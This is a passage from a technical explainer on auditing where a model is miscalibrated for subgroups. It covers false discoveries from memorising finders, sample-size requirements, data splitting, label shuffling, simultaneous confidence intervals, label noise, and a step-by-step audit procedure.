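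0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

The true groups, A and B, score only 0.01. A perfectly calibrated model with a 70% chance of being right on every question would also score 0.21, so that score doesn't show whether any group is really miscalibrated.

Maximising Group-ECE favours this split because dividing a group in two never lowers the score, since the average of two squared residuals is at least as large as the square of their average. The score can therefore rise until all the residuals within each group are equal. If all the answers have the same confidence, two groups are enough to reach that point.

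The miscalibration disappears on new data, where the finder has to assign each answer to a group by its features alone. No feature is related to the outcome for the calibrated model, so about 70% of the new answers are right in each group. With 1,000 new answers, Group-ECE falls to about 2 × 0.21 / 1,000 = 0.0004. A correction based on the memorised groups would still make the predictions worse, because it raises the confidence to 1 in one group and lowers it to 0 in the other. If the finder puts 70% of new answers in the "right" group, the Brier score doubles from 0.21 to 0.42.

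Even a simple finder can memorise its training answers. A linear rule with 999 features can separate almost any 1,000 answers into right and wrong, and the hidden states of language models usually have thousands of features. With fewer features, the finder memorises in part. A linear regression on 50 irrelevant features lowers the squared error on its own 1,000 training answers by 50 × 0.21 / 1,000 = 0.0105 on average, slightly more than the 0.01 reduction from knowing the true groups. On new answers, it raises the error by about the same amount.

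A minimum group size doesn't prevent memorisation, since the memorised groups contain 700 and 300 answers. The miscalibration-field method's penalty on small neighbourhoods doesn't prevent it either, because a network could move all the right answers to one point and all the wrong ones to another. Allowing only a few groups doesn't help, since there are only two memorised groups, although Yang, Zhan and Gan did get worse results with more than two.

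Limiting the functions that the finder can compute helps it avoid fitting noise, for instance by using shallow trees, a few features or a penalty on large weights. The auditor has to choose the penalty's strength using data that the finder didn't train on, much as MCGrad stops adding trees once the validation loss rises.

### How large a gap can chance produce?

A search through attributes or tree leaves usually can't memorise every outcome, but it compares many candidate groups and reports the worst. For the same calibrated model, with an accuracy of 0.7 and candidate groups of 100 answers each, the mean residual of one group has a standard error of √(0.21/100), or about 0.046. The largest mean residual in either direction is typically about 0.08 among 10 independent candidates, 0.12 among 100 and around 0.15 among 1,000.

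A real group of 100 answers with a gap of 0.10 would be hard to notice in such a search, because about 35 of the 1,000 calibrated groups would have a gap at least that large by chance. Overlapping candidates behave like a smaller number of independent ones, so the figures for an actual search are usually somewhat lower.

Selection can exaggerate real gaps too. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) audited the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions about linked tables, using half to choose patterns and the other half to check them. In the first half, the error rate on questions that needed a long chain of lookups was 67 percentage points higher than on the rest, but in the second half it was only 48 points higher. The pattern was real, since the researchers had built it into the questions.

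Held-out data gives an honest estimate if the group contains enough of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 at the 5% level, when accuracy is about 0.7, an auditor needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.21 / 0.05² ≈ 660

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors at which a two-sided test rejects, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power. All 660 examples must belong to the group, so a group that makes up a tenth of the inputs requires 6,600 held-out examples. Detecting a gap of 0.10 requires about 165 group members, and detecting a gap of 0.02 requires about 4,100.

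The required group size grows slowly with the number of groups tested. If the auditor divides the 5% equally between 20 groups, each needs about 1,250 members, and with 1,000 groups each needs about 2,000. Dependence between examples can matter as much. If the 660 answers come from 66 documents, ten from each, and the residuals within a document have a correlation of 0.1, the answers provide only as much information as about 350 independent ones.

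Small audits fall far short of these numbers. Repantis and colleagues also took 150 questions from MuSiQue and 115 from LongBench v2, two public benchmarks. SliceLine, which searches through combinations of attributes, found groups with high error rates in both samples, but Repantis and colleagues' own procedure confirmed none of 48 candidate properties.

Their simulations suggest that this result means little. When a property raised the true error rate from 40% to 50%, the procedure confirmed it in only 1.5% to 3.7% of runs, and it reached 80% power only for differences of about 36 to 47 percentage points. Even a single comparison chosen in advance would need about 770 examples, half with the property and half without, to detect a 10-point difference with 80% power.

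### What learning theory adds

Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, derive how much data an auditor needs for every measured calibration error to be within ε of the true one. They consider groups with at least a share γ of the inputs, and confidence intervals with at least a share ψ of the group. The required number of examples is proportional to:

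ln(G · H / (δλ)) / (ε² · γ · ψ)

G is the number of groups, H the number of models considered, λ the width of the confidence intervals and δ the allowed chance of failure. An audit of one fixed model has H = 1. With ε = 0.05 and γ = ψ = 0.1, the factor 1/(ε²γψ) is 40,000, which would put 400 examples in the smallest combination of group and interval. The full bound multiplies this factor by the logarithm and a constant. Shabat and colleagues also prove that no analysis can improve the dependence on ε, γ and ψ.

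Since G appears inside a logarithm, going from a thousand groups to a million less than doubles the amount of data required. But the formula assumes that the auditor fixed the class of groups beforehand. A finder that can memorise n outcomes can produce any of 2^n splits, and the logarithm of 2^n grows in proportion to n. Collecting more data then raises the requirement just as fast, so the requirement is never met.

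Learning a multicalibrated model takes more data than checking one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) weights each group's expected calibration error by the group's size and takes the highest result as the model's error. If the number of groups may grow as the target error ε shrinks, a learner needs about 1/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Overall calibration, or calibration on a fixed number of groups, needs about 1/ε². At ε = 0.05, this means 8,000 examples compared with 400, ignoring constant factors.

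The proof constructs about 1/ε kinds of input whose true probabilities rise in steps, and chooses groups so that a multicalibrated model must estimate nearly every step. Each estimate takes about 1/ε² examples, so the total is about 1/ε³. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives a bound for more general forecasts in which the number of groups, G, affects only a separate term proportional to ln(G)/ε². When ε is small, the precision requirement therefore adds more to the number of examples needed than a long list of groups does.

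### Testing on data the search did not use

Splitting the data protects against mistaking noise for a real group, even when the finder memorises the data it searches. The held-out outcomes were not used to choose the groups, so a group's mean residual on them behaves as if the group had been named in advance. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026), which covers subgroups in studies of treatments, describes splitting as assumption-free but warns that the smaller sample can reduce statistical power.

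Suppose an auditor has 10,000 labelled answers and a group makes up a tenth of them. If the auditor had named the group beforehand, they could test all 1,000 members and would have a 93% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05. If they use half of the data to find the group, only 500 members remain for the test and the chance drops to 68%. The search is also limited to half of the data.

Repeating the split and averaging the results doesn't fully solve this. *Chiseling* (2025) points out that each split produces different groups, so the average doesn't describe any single group. Small groups change the most. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) finds groups with decision trees and warns that estimates for small leaves may not recur in another split. It recommends re-estimating each leaf's miscalibration on independent data and repeating the analysis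 without the smallest leaves.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, split the data to test only whether any poorly calibrated group exists. They train several models on one part to predict the residual. For each model, they sort the other examples by predicted residual and, starting from the largest, add up the observed residuals, each multiplied by the predicted one. If a model has found an underconfident group, its sum climbs steeply before it levels off or falls. The test statistic is the highest value that any of the sums reaches.

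Feng and colleagues estimate how high the sum gets by chance by redrawing the held-out outcomes many times from the model's own probabilities, shifted by a tolerance. This simulates the worst acceptable model, one that is off by exactly the tolerance on every input. They prove that the false alarm rate stays within the chosen limit for any sample size and any residual models. A more powerful version uses cross-validation, but its guarantee holds only as the sample grows.

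Without a tolerance, a test with enough data would reject every real model, because calibration for every combination of inputs is practically unachievable (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, 2024). But a tolerance lowers the test's power. Suppose the finder separates A from B perfectly and 250 of the held-out answers are in A. A one-sided test at the 5% level then has about a 98% chance of detecting the underconfidence on A if the tolerance is zero, but about 58% if it is 0.05.

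Feng and colleagues audited random forests that predicted death within a year for patients at a San Francisco hospital. With a tolerance of 0.025 and samples of 4,000 to 8,000 patients, their test detected underestimated risks in up to 100% of the repetitions, more than five times the rate of the other tests. Using plots, they traced the problem to patients under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%.

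The most useful residual model was usually kernel logistic regression rather than another random forest, probably because the audited forest had already captured most of the patterns that such trees can represent. An auditor should therefore try at least one subgroup finder of a different type from the audited model.

### Shuffling the labels and rerunning the search

While a split tests the groups that a search returned, rerunning the search on shuffled labels tests the search itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did this for six of their 48 model-dataset pairs. They shuffled the training and validation labels 20 times, leaving the test labels unchanged, and each time repeated the whole procedure, from learning the representation to picking the worse region. The gap is again the worse region's calibration error minus the overall calibration error. The last two columns come from a separate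 check, in which they retrained with different random seeds.

| Dataset and model | Gap, real labels | Mean gap, shuffled labels | Correlation between seeds | Same sign between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 | 0.87 | 79% |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.84 | 86% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.95 | 86% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 | 0.96 | 83% |
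| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 | 0.98 | 91% |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.81 | 82% |

Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF is the uncomfortable case, because the search found a gap almost half as large as the real one when the labels were shuffled. The real gap is still about ten standard deviations above the shuffled average, so it is not just an artefact of the search. But the map alone would have been very weak evidence, because the estimated field had a standard deviation of 0.199 with real labels and 0.174 with shuffled ones.

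Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the variation in the shuffled fields to random fluctuations, which local averaging can amplify. That doesn't explain the gap very well, since noise in the training labels shouldn't repeatedly lead to regions where calibration error is higher on the real test labels. A likelier cause is that shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the model's confidence, p(x). After a shuffle, every training answer has the same chance of being right, the base rate b, so the expected residual is b − p(x) instead of zero.

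The method can therefore learn to separate high-confidence inputs from low-confidence ones. If the model is miscalibrated at high or low confidence, one of these regions will have a higher calibration error than the whole test set. On this reading, most of the 0.063 is ordinary miscalibration that a reliability diagram would show, and part of the 0.135 may be too.

Other ways of scrambling the labels avoid this problem. Redrawing each label from the model's confidence, as Feng and colleagues do, simulates a perfectly calibrated model. Shuffling labels only among answers with nearly the same confidence preserves the reliability diagram but breaks every other link between labels and answers, so anything the search finds with the real labels beyond what it finds with the shuffled ones is miscalibration that the diagram hides. The choice of method hardly matters in the running example, because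 every confidence is 0.7.

The audit also used only 20 shuffles per pair, so the lowest possible p-value for each is 1/21, or about 0.048. It covered six of the 48 pairs, which the researchers chose because their fields had varied a lot or moderately, so the results don't carry over to the other 42.

Agreement between seeds shows that a map doesn't depend on the network's random starting values, but the map could still reflect noise in the labels, because every run appears to use the same training data. The three pairs with the highest correlations are also the three with a gap after shuffling, which suggests that a map may be stable partly because it follows the model's confidence. Training on two separate halves of the data and comparing the maps would be a harder test.

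The number of shuffles matters for other methods as well. Repantis and colleagues shuffle the properties of the questions instead of the labels and use the resulting "decoys" to set a threshold. When there were no real patterns to find, the procedure with 100 decoys and the LongBench v2 settings selected at least one false pattern in 23.0% of runs, and in 8.5% of runs at least one also passed the check on held-out questions. With 1,000 decoys, a false pattern passed that check in 3.7% of runs.

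The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard alternative, did better. It adjusts the threshold for p-values to limit the expected share of false findings among those reported. When applied to exact permutation tests, it selected a false pattern in 4.6% of runs and confirmed a false pattern in 1.4%.

### Intervals that hold for many groups at once

An ordinary confidence interval is designed for a single group, so if an auditor computes 95% intervals for the calibration errors of 1,000 calibrated groups, about 50 will exclude zero by chance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also acknowledge that their bootstrap intervals treat the learned map and the chosen region as fixed, which leaves out the uncertainty from learning the map and selecting the region.

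Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct confidence intervals that hold for all groups simultaneously. They resample the audit data with replacement several hundred times, recompute every group's error each time, and record the largest deviation from the original estimates. For 95% confidence, the 95th percentile of these largest deviations sets the width of the intervals. Because the resampling preserves the overlap between groups, this method loses less power than dividing the 5% error allowance equally among the groups.

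Small groups are the main difficulty because their estimates vary most and would dominate the maximum across groups. Cherian and Candès first stabilise the maximum by giving small groups much less weight. This makes the interval for a group containing a tenth of the data about 100 times as wide as the interval for the full dataset, when about three times as wide would be enough. Rescaling restores a sensible width for groups above a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, but widens the intervals for the largest groups.

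The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In one simulation, the rescaled 90% intervals all contained their true values in 81% of trials with 200 examples and 88% with 1,600.

Such intervals can also show that a model is adequate. In one example, an auditor used 4,000 observations to check prediction sets with a target coverage of 90% on 1,275 ranges of the input. The method established with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% on every range of length 1.

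To report failures, Cherian and Candès use a weaker guarantee that gives more statistical power. It limits the expected share of false reports among the flagged groups, for example to 10%. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, their method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 as having a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average.

To audit calibration, the auditor applies the method to the residuals and splits each group by confidence level. The class of groups can be infinite if it is simple enough, such as all intervals or all rectangles. For groups that come from a regression tree, Cherian and Candès recommend growing the tree on one part of the audit data and using the other part to decide which leaves to flag. They also cover soft groups, whose weights vary smoothly with the input, though the bounds for these groups can be conservative.

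Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, combine a data split with joint intervals. They train a random forest to predict the outcome, and put inputs in the same group, or "pocket", if they fall in the same leaf in many trees. They don't use the audited model's errors to form the pockets, so they can use the same pockets to audit several models. They then fix the pockets and test them on separate data.

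They test a pocket only if it has at least 100 audit observations, 10 expected events and 10 expected non-events. They compute the expected counts from the predictions, so the outcomes can't influence which pockets they test. When the data come from hospitals, a pocket must also include at least 15 hospitals, and no hospital may supply more than 20% of the pocket's observations. They report pockets that don't meet these requirements as untested and don't merge them to make them large enough.

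In 12 of 15 simulated scenarios, this audit located the smaller of two planted errors better than every available alternative. The false alarm rate stayed near or below 5%, except when the observations came from a few strongly correlated units. A grouping learned from one model's residuals did better than the audit when the planted error was unrelated to the outcome.

An exploratory analysis of intensive-care data found that the APACHE IVa score predicted more than twice the observed mortality rate in a low-risk group containing half of the stays with a prediction.

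### Wrong labels

All of these tests assume that the labels are correct. Labeling errors don't always average out with more data, and held-out labels from the same source contain the same kinds of error. If annotators flip a random share e of the labels, a group with a true accuracy of q appears to have an accuracy of q + e(1 − 2q). When e is 10%, an accuracy of 0.70 looks like 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.95 looks like 0.86. A calibrated model would then seem overconfident by 0.09 on answers that are right 95% of the time, and the gap would still appear in a large held-out sample.

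Lahoti and colleagues used the Adult census data to test how corrupted training labels affect their adversarial reweighting and an earlier method, which concentrates on the examples with the highest losses regardless of their features. They set the earlier method to protect any group with at least 20% of the data. They flipped the labels of a random share of the training examples, repeated this ten times, and measured AUC for women on test data with the original labels. The two methods did about equally well while fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong. Above 20%, the loss-based method got much worse, probably because mislabelled examples alone could then make up the whole group with the highest losses.

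Label noise also hurt adversarial reweighting, because neither method can distinguish a model's mistake from a wrong label. Random flips are probably the easier case for it, since a linear adversary can't identify them from their features. Actual labelling errors often cluster, for instance when annotators misread one type of question. A group finder would then return that type as a weakness of the model, and only new labels could show whether it is one.

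### What each remedy guarantees and costs

| Remedy | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | With enough data, measured gaps are close to the true ones for every group in the class | Misses groups outside the class |
| Minimum group size | Less noise in each group's average, but no protection against memorising | Leaves small groups unexamined |
| Regularisation | None in general, though it usually reduces fitted noise | Weakens real patterns and needs separate data for tuning |
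| Sample splitting | An honest estimate for each group, whatever the finder | Fewer examples for both the search and the test |
| Shuffled or redrawn labels | A known rate of false alarms for the whole search, if the scrambling matches the hypothesis | Many reruns, and no verdict on individual groups |
| Simultaneous inference | Intervals or flags that allow for the number of groups | Wider intervals, above all for small groups |

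None of these methods corrects wrong labels. Splitting the data gives the best protection against false discoveries when the finder is a neural network, because it requires no assumption about what the finder can compute. If the search returns several groups, simultaneous inference is still needed.

### A procedure for an audit

1. **Set the targets before looking at any outcomes.** Write down the smallest gap that matters, the smallest group worth reporting and the number of groups to test. For a gap of 0.05, five groups and an accuracy near 0.7, testing each group at the 1% level keeps the overall rate of false alarms within 5%. An 80% chance of detecting the gap then takes about 980 held-out answers per group, or 9,800 in total if the smallest group has a tenth of the inputs.
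2. **Split the data by independent unit.** All the questions about one document, or all the records of one patient, should go to the same side.
3. **Search on the discovery side only.** Give the finder the input and the confidence but not the true label. Choose its settings by cross-validation.
4. **Rerun the whole search on scrambled labels.** Redraw them from the confidence or shuffle them among answers of similar confidence, at least 100 times. Score every run on discovery data that the finder didn't train on. If the real search doesn't beat 95% of these runs, report that it found no evidence of a group, along with the size of gap it could have detected. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) likewise advises auditors to report statistical power and the adjustment for multiple tests, and not just estimates.
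5. **Fix the definitions and assign the held-out inputs.** Use counts and confidences, but not outcomes, to decide which groups are large enough to test. List the others as untested.
6. **Compute each group's mean residual with a joint interval.** Suppose a group has 980 held-out answers and a mean residual of −0.08. Its interval runs from about −0.118 to −0.042, so the model is overconfident there, but perhaps by less than 0.05. With a mean residual of −0.10, the interval would end at −0.062 and the auditor could report a gap above 0.05. An interval that lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05 rules out an average error of that size.
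7. **Check the labels.** Ask someone who can't see the model's answers to relabel a random sample from each reported group and from the remaining data.
8. **Use the held-out data once.** If the results suggest a better definition of a group, test it on new examples. Keeping part of the data in reserve for this works only with a large dataset. In the examples of *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* (2026), splitting becomes effective at about 10,000 observations.
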